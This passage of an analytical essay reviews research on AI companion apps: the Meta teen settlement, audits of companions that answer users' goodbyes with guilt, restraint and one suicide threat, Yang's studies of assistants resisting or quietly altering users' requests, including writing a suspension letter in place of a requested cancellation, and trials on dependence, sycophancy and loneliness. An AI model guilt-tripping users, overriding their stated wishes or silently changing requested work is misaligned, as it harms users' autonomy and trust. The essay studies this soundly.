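Later that month, eight days into a trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 51 attorneys general. It agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years. It admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists the terms, which still needed court approval at the time. Users under 18 get two hours a day by default and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can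 lift either restriction. Under-18s can also choose a feed that isn't personalised by an algorithm. Lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue.

These limits resemble those in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, except that the user doesn't choose them. That may be reasonable for a 14-year-old, who may not yet have a settled view of how much social media is good for her. The settlement sets no such limits for adults.

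If rival platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit drops to one hour and the night block lengthens. Meta argues in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app move to another. The company has an interest in restricting its competitors, but the 12 minutes that moved to other apps in the experiment suggest that it is at least partly right. Shared rules also ease the collective trap, since a teenager misses less at one in the morning if her friends are offline too.

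Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, objects to how the states obtained these rules. Meta will pay them $5 billion of the total only if they persuade its competitors to make similar commitments. TikTok settled with Alabama a month later, on terms she considers weaker, and will pay that state another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle. She argues that the First Amendment would bar many of these rules if a legislature passed them, and that the young people subject to them had no chance to challenge them. Texas made its own deal with Meta, while New Mexico and Florida stayed out, and Florida was still suing in November.

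In February 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaches the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms. The Commission cited features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and a highly personalised feed. TikTok can contest the finding, and the Commission has to adopt a final decision before it can impose a fine.

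TikTok already offered tools for limiting screen time, but the Commission thought they helped little because users could dismiss them too easily. Allcott and colleagues similarly criticize the limits built into most phones, which users can override immediately, and suggest a short delay instead. Someone who has to wait a few minutes for more time is deciding about the near future, when the temptation may have passed, rather than the present. She can still have the extra time if she wants it.

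## Companion apps that resist a user's goodbye

Many users of companion apps say goodbye before they leave, which people don't do when they close a social media feed. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues, which found that about 11% to 20% of users, depending on the data set, announced that they were leaving. On some apps, more than half did so after a long conversation. De Freitas points out that this is a tempting moment for a company that earns money from engagement, because the user has said she is going but is still there to read the reply.

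Designers use the term dark pattern for a design that steers users against their own interests or intentions. An old example is confirmshaming, where a shopper who doesn't want a discount has to click something like "No thanks, I'd rather pay more". Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology defines the term more broadly in Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), as any interaction that nudges the user in a direction that puts the company's interests first. That would cover most advertising. The narrower definition can be hard to apply because outsiders seldom know what a user intends, but a user who has just said goodbye has stated an intention to leave.

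### What companions reply

De Freitas and his colleagues tested six popular apps. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent an ordinary farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, always from a new account or a fresh conversation, and grouped the manipulative ones by tactic, identifying six.

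| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "By the way I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
| Restraint | The companion grabs the user's arm and tells her she isn't going | 13% |
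| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on as if she had said nothing | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined two tactics.

An earlier version of the paper classed 43% of replies as manipulative, and the later figure is 37%. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), a summary for a talk, gives the share as "over one-third". The 37% covers only the five apps that used these tactics. Including the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish that never used them, lowers the share to 374 of 1,200 replies, or 31%.

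Among the other five apps, PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so those rates partly reflect which characters were popular. The simulated user had sent only a few messages before saying goodbye, so none of the rates shows how a companion treats someone it has talked to for a year, and the replies can't have been a response to a long relationship.

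### What the replies did to people who were leaving

The researchers tried the tactics on more than 3,300 American adults in three experiments. In the first, 1,161 people each chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. The researchers then told them to say goodbye. Jessie answered some of them neutrally ("Goodbye and take care") and the rest with one of five tactics from the audit. Participants could then end the conversation with an on-screen button or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

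In the last experiment, 1,137 people only read an exchange like this, set in a fictional company's app. They then rated, among other things, how inclined they would be to stop using it. The last column of the table gives those ratings.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds in the chat | Extra messages | Inclination to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
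| Restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply did. News reports often cite an increase in engagement of up to 14-fold. That figure is based on message counts, and it is so large because hardly anyone who got the neutral reply wrote back. The actual increase was three to four messages, or 82 seconds. If Ruth said good night every evening and the same hook worked every time, she would lose about eight hours a year.

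Participants also rated how angry, curious and guilty they had felt after Jessie's reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing the chat. The researchers then tested which of these ratings statistically accounted for the extra engagement. Curiosity did when Jessie hinted that she had one more thing to say. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages but not the extra time, which is consistent with people sending a quick retort and leaving. One participant asked, "Are you threatening me?" Guilt and expected enjoyment did not account for any of the extra engagement. This analysis is weaker evidence than the experiment itself because the researchers randomly assigned Jessie's replies but not the participants' feelings.

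The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which participants had written back. Three-quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. After Jessie said she feared being alone again, one participant reassured her that she had been "more than enough".

The second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested only messages that play on the fear of missing out. They kept people chatting as effectively after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one. People who got these messages were more curious than those who got a neutral goodbye (about 68 points against 52 after the longer conversation), but did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than the neutral group did. That makes it harder for a company to argue that people stayed because they were enjoying themselves.

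Participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes at most and said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so it isn't surprising that guilt had no effect. It might affect Ruth more. De Freitas (2026, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*) argues that people have separate motives for seeking comfort and for giving it, and that a companion acting distressed appeals to both. By leaving, Ruth would lose a source of comfort and feel she was abandoning someone who needed her. De Freitas predicts that such pleas will work better on more attached users, but nobody has tested this. He thinks older people who have lost a spouse or a pet may be especially susceptible, since they have fewer others to look after.

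Restraint and emotional neglect put people off most. Participants were also more likely to think that a company using these tactics deserved to be sued. Appeals to the fear of missing out kept people longest but made them no more inclined to quit than a neutral goodbye did. Participants were only imagining an app, and what people say they would do is a rough guide to what they do. But if real users react similarly, a company that tracked only cancellations and complaints would drop restraint and keep appealing to the fear of missing out. De Freitas tells Karpas that the tactics people don't notice may be the most pernicious.

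De Freitas reports that when people see that a reply is meant to manipulate them, curiosity does less to keep them in the chat. This suggests that a useful disclosure would tell users about manipulative tactics. Many proposed American laws would have chatbots periodically remind users that they are not human, but Luria says that very few users are unaware of this and that they respond emotionally anyway. Ruth has known from the first day that her companion is software, but she may not know that people stayed six times as long when a companion hinted that it had one more thing to say.

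### A companion that threatened suicide

The best evidence about people in actual relationships with AI companions comes from interviews. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker of the University of Washington interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI when they were between 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. Some used companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, and others used general assistants such as ChatGPT.

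A 21-year-old woman began a relationship with a Character.AI character that another user had based on a mentally ill man in a novel. She didn't know the book, and at first the character seemed like a gentleman. Later he called her an idiot and told her to change her dress before a party. When she tried to break up with him, he said he would kill himself if she left. She left, but says the threat scared her a lot and that she is afraid to try another AI relationship.

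Another woman decided to delete Replika after her exams because she no longer needed it, but the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". A third woman's companion blocked her when they argued. She used up her free daily messages winning him back and had to pay for more, so the quarrel made money for the provider, whether or not anyone planned it.

Chen and Hiniker call such features relationship-based deceptive patterns, meaning interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users act in the product's interests rather than their own. A decent person may therefore find it harder to leave than a selfish one would. Smoothing over a quarrel and comforting someone who is upset are good habits among friends, and a companion can trigger them without losing anything.

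Their first recommendation is that companions let users leave and accept a break-up gracefully. They also suggest that a companion shouldn't end every message with a question, since loving partners don't do that to each other. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* similarly recommends that teenagers' chatbots show no jealousy, neediness or distress when a user disengages. It is hard to think of a good objection to this advice, and a companion that follows it can still tell Ruth that it enjoyed talking to her.

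Sixteen interviews can't show how common these experiences are. Chen and Hiniker recruited on Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and approached some people because they had posted about their companions. Participants chose which excerpts to share. The one suicide threat among the 16 people therefore can't be used to estimate how many users receive one. Six of the 16 had ended their relationships, so leaving was possible for them, though people who never managed to leave might be less willing to talk about it.

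### Assistants that hold users to what they said before

A companion that remembers what a user has said can also use it to resist her goodbye. If Ruth said in March that she never wanted to lose her companion, and in November she asks to delete her account, it could treat the earlier remark as a better guide to what she wants than the request. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, calls this relational schema lock-in, which happens when an AI system lets its accumulated understanding of a user override her current request without her authorisation.

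Yang collected 118 public reports, mostly from Reddit, about how AI systems used past conversations or handled a user's wish to change course. They include accounts of companions that begged not to be deleted, and of one user who shelved a planned deletion after the companions cried. In some role-playing apps, the system wrote the user's character as staying after the user had decided the character would leave.

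To test whether conversation history was the cause, Yang ran an experiment on six general-purpose models. Each spent ten rounds discussing a personnel decision with a simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex. The executive then reversed the position the conversation had been heading towards and asked for a letter putting the new decision into effect. The models did not write the letter in 73 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in only four of its 45 runs, usually asking the executive to explain or reconsider first, while GPT-5.5 wrote it every time. When five of the models got the same requests with no conversation beforehand, they complied in all 130 runs. Some resistance also appeared in the letters themselves, as 71 of the 197 contained changes nobody had asked for, such as an added apology.

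A further experiment tested how this kind of resistance affects people's decisions. In a simulated investment, 360 participants wrote a letter of support for a start-up with an assistant's help, later decided to pull out, and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant's replies were scripted. When it simply complied, 88% of participants sent the letter. When it first questioned or opposed the decision, between 47% and 60% did. In another group, the assistant wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it, without pointing out the difference, and 75% sent it. Of the 45 people who did, 11 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. The group as a whole felt hardly any more pressure to change their minds than people whose assistant had simply complied.

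For Ruth, the equivalent would be asking her companion to close her account and getting a warm reply that it had put everything on hold. She might not notice that she still had an account. If the companion openly pleaded with her to stay, she would at least know that it was trying to change her mind.

Some participants changed course for reasons other than the assistant. Even when it complied without comment, 43% ended up preferring suspension to cancellation. Some second thoughts are genuine, which is a reason to let people pause. But in one group, where the assistant only asked whether participants would like to hear its view before going ahead, just 61% went on to send the letter. A provider that adds a polite "Are you sure?" to its deletion page should expect some people who meant to leave to stay.

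Yang also describes a case in which an assistant was right to hold a user to what he had said earlier. A programmer who wanted to learn had told the assistant at the start of a project never to give him complete code. When he later asked for some, it refused, and he was delighted. The assistant was following a small self-binding directive he had given it. Ruth's remark in March expressed affection. She didn't ask her companion to stop her from leaving, and it shouldn't treat her remark as if she had.

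### Where the pleading comes from

Chen and Hiniker write that companions "are designed to hold onto their users". Their interviews show what the companions did, but not why. A product manager may have asked for companions that cling to users, or a company may have tested many versions and kept the one with the longest sessions, much as slot-machine makers do. A model trained on novels and film scripts may also plead because abandoned lovers in fiction plead. Another user had written the male character who threatened suicide.

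Yang's experiment with Alex makes an unplanned origin more plausible, because several models resisted even though no company makes money by keeping Alex out of a job. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that general models can behave badly as companions when their only instruction is a description of the character. The study tested ten models for 13 kinds of harm, including manipulation and control but also hate speech and sexual content. The share of conversations with harmful behaviour rose from 9.8% after one exchange to 28.1% after seven. However, another model played the user and deliberately pushed for the harm, so these are not rates for ordinary conversations.

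The differences between models and apps suggest that providers bear some responsibility for the problem. After seven exchanges, the rate in *CompanionSafe* was about 5% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 58% for Qwen3-32B. A provider chooses its model and can run a test like this before launch. Flourish shows that an app can let users leave without pressing them to stay, although a wellness app may also be built for and attract a different kind of conversation.

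Role-play raises a further difficulty, because some users want a jealous or needy character. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of chatbot behaviour, has its grader look for cliffhangers and guilt-inducing language but ignore them if the user explicitly asked for a companion or an always-available persona. That exemption seems too broad. Someone who asks for a friend who is always there has agreed to warmth, but hardly to reproaches when she logs off. If she asks for a possessive vampire, she has agreed to possessiveness within the story. She still needs a way to step outside the story, like the agreed word or gesture that stops touch in psychedelic therapy, and the chatbot should stop playing the vampire when she uses it.

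### Whether manipulation has to be intended

If nobody intended the pleading, did anyone manipulate Ruth? The Belmont Report treats coercion as intentional, so the 21-year-old's companion did not coerce her unless someone at Character.AI, or the user who wrote the character, meant it to make such threats. But suppose there are two copies of Ruth's app. In one, an employee has written an instruction to make users feel guilty about leaving. In the other, a model trained on many romances produces the same guilt-inducing sentence without that instruction. Ruth's decision seems no freer in the second case, since she reads the same words, feels the same guilt and stays.

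One objection is that the same reasoning would apply to a dog that whines at the door. The whining may keep its owner at home, but nobody thinks she stays involuntarily. However, the whining is a true sign that the dog wants her there. There is no good evidence that a companion suffers when Ruth closes the app, so its plea appeals to a reason that probably doesn't exist. She may know this and still feel guilty. A fair test is whether she would still stay if someone explained, at that moment, where the plea came from and what it tends to do to people. If she wouldn't, her staying is poor evidence of what she wants, whether or not anyone intended that effect.

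Intent still matters for blame and for what is likely to happen next. A person determined to keep Ruth from leaving will try something else when guilt stops working. An app that produces a guilt-inducing phrase by accident won't change its approach unless the company keeps testing for replies that hold people longer. A provider can also become responsible for replies it didn't plan. It can read its own logs, and the Harvard audit gives it strong reason to do so. If it finds that its companions beg users to stay and doesn't change them, it has chosen to let the begging continue. The Los Angeles jury that found Meta and Google negligent didn't need to find that either company had set out to addict anyone.

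How much this undermines consent depends on what the person was trying to leave. Someone who stays 98 seconds to hear one more thing has lost very little, and her consent to the arrangement as a whole is about as good as before. None of the experiments followed people who were trying to delete an account or end a relationship. If Ruth decides to delete the app for good but stays because her companion threatens to kill itself, staying doesn't renew her consent. The provider should treat her first request as a withdrawal of consent and act on it.

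Guaranteeing that the delete button works would solve part of the problem. China already forbids companion services to obstruct a user's exit, and several governments regulate how companies handle subscription cancellations. But Jessie's users could see a button for ending the conversation, and many stayed for her reply. The reply to a goodbye therefore has to change too, and the researchers' neutral version, which wished people a calm and peaceful day, would be good enough.

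## Trials of how chatbots change their users

Even if Ruth's companion let her leave with a calm goodbye, her provider should still tell her how a year of using it might affect her. The leaflet that comes with a prescription drug lists side effects and how common they are, and those figures come largely from trials that randomly assign who takes the drug. Interviews and Reddit posts can't provide such figures for companions, because nobody knows how the same people would have fared without a chatbot. Researchers have now run several randomised trials of chatbots, and a provider could quote them.

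### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first large trials, a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In the trial, 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more engaging one, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they used.

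A provider could truthfully tell users that, in this trial, neither an engaging voice nor personal conversation made people measurably more dependent within a month. It couldn't say that using ChatGPT is harmless, because everyone in the trial used it. It also couldn't say that heavy use causes harm, because participants chose how much to talk, and lonely people may have talked more.

### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

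Psychologists distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek it out or continue). The two usually go together, but a gambler may crave the next game while enjoying it less and less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots can also make users want them more while enjoying them less. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

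Researchers used a steering vector to vary how relationship-seeking a chatbot was. A steering vector is a pattern of numbers that can be added to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtracted to weaken it. At the warmest of five settings, the model joked, talked about itself, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in the user. At the coldest, it was formal and impersonal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the settings for four weeks, with a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday. Half discussed their emotional lives and half debated government policy. Half had a model that remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions a month later.

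In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was four points. People had come to like the warm versions slightly less and the cold ones more, so boredom with the trial can't fully explain the change.

Meanwhile, participants showed growing signs of wanting the chatbot. Each week they rated how sad they felt when conversations ended. These ratings were about six points higher with the warm versions. They rose by about two points a week overall, and slightly faster with the warm versions. At the end, people who had talked to a warm version were six points more interested in having an AI companion in future. People who had only a single session showed no such effect a month later.

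The effects were largest with a moderately warm model, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models were becoming warmer. The typical 2025 model was already closer to the setting that produced the most attachment than to any other.

They also sorted participants by whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month.

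| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% | 59.0% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% | 41.1% |

The 23% of participants who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less are weak evidence of growing dependence. Wanting rose in 68.2% of participants and liking fell in 41.1%, so 28% would have had both changes if the two were unrelated. The actual figure is lower, which means that liking and wanting tended to move together. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one, about one extra person wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which would fit rates of roughly 25% with the warm version and 21% with the cold one. When the chatbot was warm and the conversations were also personal, as with most companions, the figure was one extra person in 11.

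The trial shows a modest gap between liking and wanting, but its main measure of wanting, sadness, is open to question. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people can be sad that something is ending even if it had begun to bore them. The greater interest in future companionship is harder to explain that way.

This weakens the argument that users consent each day by opening the app. If a user can want the app more while liking it less, her return shows mainly that she wants to come back. Ruth reinstalled the app after four days, and she might have done so even if she no longer enjoyed it much.

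Participants felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, and the decline was faster with the warm versions. A fall in liking isn't always a bad sign, since excitement also fades in a good marriage while attachment deepens, but spouses normally come to understand each other better. Warmth lifted participants' mood a little after each conversation, but after a month it had made no difference to their emotional health, and any effect on loneliness and social connection was too small to detect.

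Using a warm version for a month also made people about five points more inclined to believe that AI systems are really conscious. That could make leaving harder, since people who think their companion has feelings have more reason to feel guilty about abandoning it.

### Turning to a chatbot before a friend

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), Shi, Fang and colleagues asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with a person or a chatbot. They then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute conversation with one or the other, regardless of their choice. People rated the chatbot's support above a human's only if they had chosen the chatbot. But talking to a chatbot made people more willing to choose one in future, even if they had originally asked for a human.

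Shi and colleagues also analysed a 28-day study with OpenAI, apparently the same trial that Fang and colleagues reported. Daily conversations shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. This is consistent with the trial's finding that personal topics had no significant effect on loneliness or dependence, because people can come to prefer talking to a chatbot about their troubles before they see less of their friends, if they ever do.

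One reason may be that chatbots tend to agree with people. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. Some talked to a sycophantic chatbot, which affirmed their views and reasoning. Others talked to a neutral chatbot, a chatbot that challenged them, or no chatbot at all. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

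By the end of the trial, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those who used the neutral chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot's users did not spend less time with others.

That difference is 0.20 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, the chance that a random person from the higher group scores above a random person from the lower one is

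Φ(d ÷ √2),

where d is the difference in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 0.20 the chance is about 56%, compared with 50% if the chatbots had the same effect. Ruth would probably not notice a change that small in herself. But the trial lasted only three weeks, and nobody knows whether the effect keeps growing, levels off or fades.

The researchers chose topics where uncritical agreement could do harm, so ordinary use might have a weaker effect. But they found no sign that the effects were concentrated among people with few social ties, so a provider shouldn't tell sociable users they have nothing to worry about.

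Wiping a companion chatbot's memory each night might do little to prevent attachment. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this at Google DeepMind. Each day for five days, 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships. One version remembered earlier sessions, another had a summary of the user's answers to a questionnaire, and a third knew nothing about the user. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful and competent they thought it was, depended more on repeated use than on what it knew about them. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that memory had no effect on how much people liked the chatbot, though it made them see it as slightly more of a friend. But five days is a short time for memory to matter, and a companion that remembers a whole year may have a different effect.

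### Conversations that users rate highly

A provider might propose letting users choose between an agreeable companion and a more candid one. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels and pick one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, not that its advice was better. Given this choice, Ruth might well pick the version that would make her friends seem less satisfying.

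In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used AI classifiers to examine about 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They looked for conversations that could disempower a user by distorting her beliefs about reality, replacing her own value judgements or leading her to act against her values. For example, a chatbot might declare a user's partner abusive after hearing one side of a quarrel, then write the break-up message for her. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations but were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters.

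Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. The pattern reversed when there were signs that a user had acted on the chatbot's words or adopted its value judgements, and some of these users expressed regret. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations highly, as might be expected of people who did not know the beliefs were false.

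Most users never rate a conversation, and the study can't show what happened to them afterwards. Still, the study is a real example of the problem with later endorsement that arose with brain implants. High ratings would therefore not show that a provider's companion was good for people.

### Relief from loneliness

Experiments have also found benefits. De Freitas reviews several in which talking to an AI companion made people less lonely, both straight after a conversation and over a week. It helped more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a chatbot built for tasks, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. This seems to be mainly because people felt heard. In another study, texting an AI companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned human peer, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

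*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a semester-long trial among university students of Flourish, the wellness app that never pleaded with departing users in the Harvard audit. Loneliness fell both among students who received the app and among those who didn't, but slightly faster with the app. Sense of belonging also improved a little more with the app. The standardised effects were tiny, at 0.03 for loneliness and 0.04 for belonging. Users opened the app on three or four days a week on average, when the trial required only two, so a companion app can evidently attract people without pleading with them to stay.

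Most participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* also thought their AI relationships had been good for them. Some were already in therapy and used companions for support between sessions. One had been frustrated by a therapist who kept offering advice, and appreciated a companion that would just listen.

These results are compatible with those of Kirk and colleagues, who found better moods after conversations but no improvement over a month. A companion may relieve loneliness for an evening without making a person less lonely in general. That relief still matters to Ruth, who knows nobody in the city, and a disclosure that omitted it would be as misleading as one that omitted dependence. But it doesn't follow that using the companion for a second year would double the benefit.

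### Whether heavy use causes harm

Many surveys find that heavy users of companion chatbots are lonelier than other people. This could easily be true even if the chatbots did no harm. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people are lonely, and that 40% of the lonely people and 10% of the others become heavy users of a chatbot that has no effect on anyone. The heavy users include 120 lonely people and 70 others, so 63% of them are lonely, compared with 22% of everyone else. If the chatbot instead cured 30 of those 120 people of their loneliness, 47% of heavy users would still be lonely, and a survey would still make the chatbot look harmful.

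Studies that follow people over time provide somewhat better evidence. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and were also more likely to use them for companionship and tell them personal things. This sustained use was associated with lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for how people had felt at the start. Heavier users spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of the association.

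This fits the worry that companions displace friends, but the researchers measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey. Someone whose best friend had moved away would probably see fewer people, feel worse and talk to her chatbot more, even if the chatbot had caused none of these changes. The indirect effects were also small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations, and nearly two-thirds of the original participants didn't return for the follow-up.

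The most direct way to measure how chatbots affect existing users is to take chatbots away from a randomly chosen group. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They asked half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other half for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites, and people who complied for the full two weeks earned $80.

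Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the control group. By the formula above, a random person from the group without AI would have about a 53% chance of being less lonely than a random person from the control group. The group without AI also met more people face to face. Two weeks after the trial, when they could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Going without AI had no clear effect on their emotional state or general well-being.

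Of the participants, 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity rather than companionship. Some said that during the trial they asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. A chatbot may therefore displace human contact even for people who don't treat it as a friend.

The result is fragile, however. Only 74% of the control group completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the two-week group. If the controls who dropped out were mostly people who had become less lonely, that alone could produce a difference this small, although a statistical correction for dropouts gave similar estimates. Participants also knew what they had given up and may have expected to become more sociable.

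If each extra hour did extra harm, heavy users should have benefited more than light users. They didn't, although people who had held an account for longer did benefit more. For now, the evidence supports telling users that chatbots may slightly reduce their contact with other people, but not that an hour a day is safe and three hours is dangerous.

### Signs of dependence in the logs

Ruth's messages might show whether she is becoming dependent, which averages can't. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines overreliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces a person's autonomy, and distinguishes it from harm. If Ruth tells a companion chatbot that she can't cope without it, that is a sign of overreliance, while losing touch with her friends because of it is a harm.

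Researchers studied 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, leaving out those that were purely role-play. Human readers looked for 14 behaviours associated with overreliance and found at least one in 63.2% of the histories. Harm was visible in 10.5%. In some set-ups, freely available AI models could detect 12 of the 14 satisfactorily, so a provider could run such checks on its own computers without sending intimate conversations to another company.

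A provider that warned users at every sign of overreliance would mostly worry people needlessly. The percentages correspond to 72 histories with such a sign and 12 with harm. Even if all 12 were among the 72, five in six warnings would go to people whose conversations showed no harm. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend responding to patterns that recur or build on one another, such as growing distress together with declining support from other people.

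Nobody has shown that these signs appear early enough to be useful. Among the donated histories with usable dates, half covered only two or three hours. To test early detection, researchers would need to follow people for months and see whether the behaviours come before the harm, which providers could do with the records they already have.

If the method works, consent could become more like the continuing process that ethicists propose for brain implants. After three months, the provider could show Ruth how her use had changed and ask whether she wanted to continue. The check would need an outside reviewer, because a company that can detect dependence can also use that information to choose which users to offer a discount on an annual subscription.

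### What a provider could tell its users

The evidence so far would support a disclosure roughly like this:

> Talking to this companion may make you feel less lonely for a while, but in a four-week trial, a friendlier chatbot did not improve people's general well-being more than a colder one. After a few weeks, you may enjoy the conversations less but feel sadder when they end. In the same trial, a friendly chatbot had this effect on about one extra person in 23, or about one extra person in 11 when the conversations were also personal. You may start to prefer taking your problems to an AI, and if the companion usually agrees with you, time with friends and family may become slightly less satisfying. People who use companions most tend to see others less and feel worse, but nobody knows how much of this the companion causes. If you leave, you may feel guilt or grief, even though you know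 this is software.

The last point comes from *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, in which knowing that a companion was artificial did not prevent teenagers from having either feeling. All the trials with stated age limits involved adults, so a provider would have even less to tell a 15-year-old.

The disclosure is short enough for Ruth to read before she signs up, but it leaves out much of what she would most want to know. None of the trials lasted longer than a semester, and she stayed for a year. Most of them used general chatbots that researchers had asked participants to talk to, rather than companions they had sought out and named. Kirk and colleagues ran their trial in spring 2025 on a model that was well behind the best ones, and a newer model may be more or less likely to produce attachment. She also can't learn from these figures what it would be like to want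 the companion more than she enjoys it.

None of the trials measured how hard it is to quit a companion for good, either. Ruth's provider could find out from its own records by counting how many of the users who joined a year ago had deleted the app and reinstalled it within a week. It could then add that number to the disclosure.

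## AI companions changed or withdrawn by their makers

Even an accurate disclosure describes the companion only as it is on the day Ruth reads it. Her provider can change the arrangement after she consents to it, because terms of service normally allow the provider to replace the underlying model, remove a feature she relies on or close the service.

A user could treat every change to her AI companion as a new offer and leave if she dislikes it, but that protects her only if leaving is easy. If leaving is painful and her friends have drifted away, she might stay even if the provider made the app considerably worse, for example by moving its memory to a more expensive subscription.

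*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when platforms changed or ended companions that people were already using. In 11, a character, a model or the whole service disappeared. In others, the company replaced the model, rationed messages or restricted what users could talk about. The reported reason was safety, the law or another company's rules in 15 cases, and commercial or organisational trouble in 11.

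The researchers analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments for 19 of these events. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose as soon as a change took effect. Several kinds of distress rose more when the change cut off ways people had related to their companion, or when the company gave them little help with the transition. The researchers included only changes that had ended users' access altogether or drawn documented complaints, so the results describe changes that went badly, not ordinary updates. They also cover only the first two weeks.

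### Replika's change in 2023

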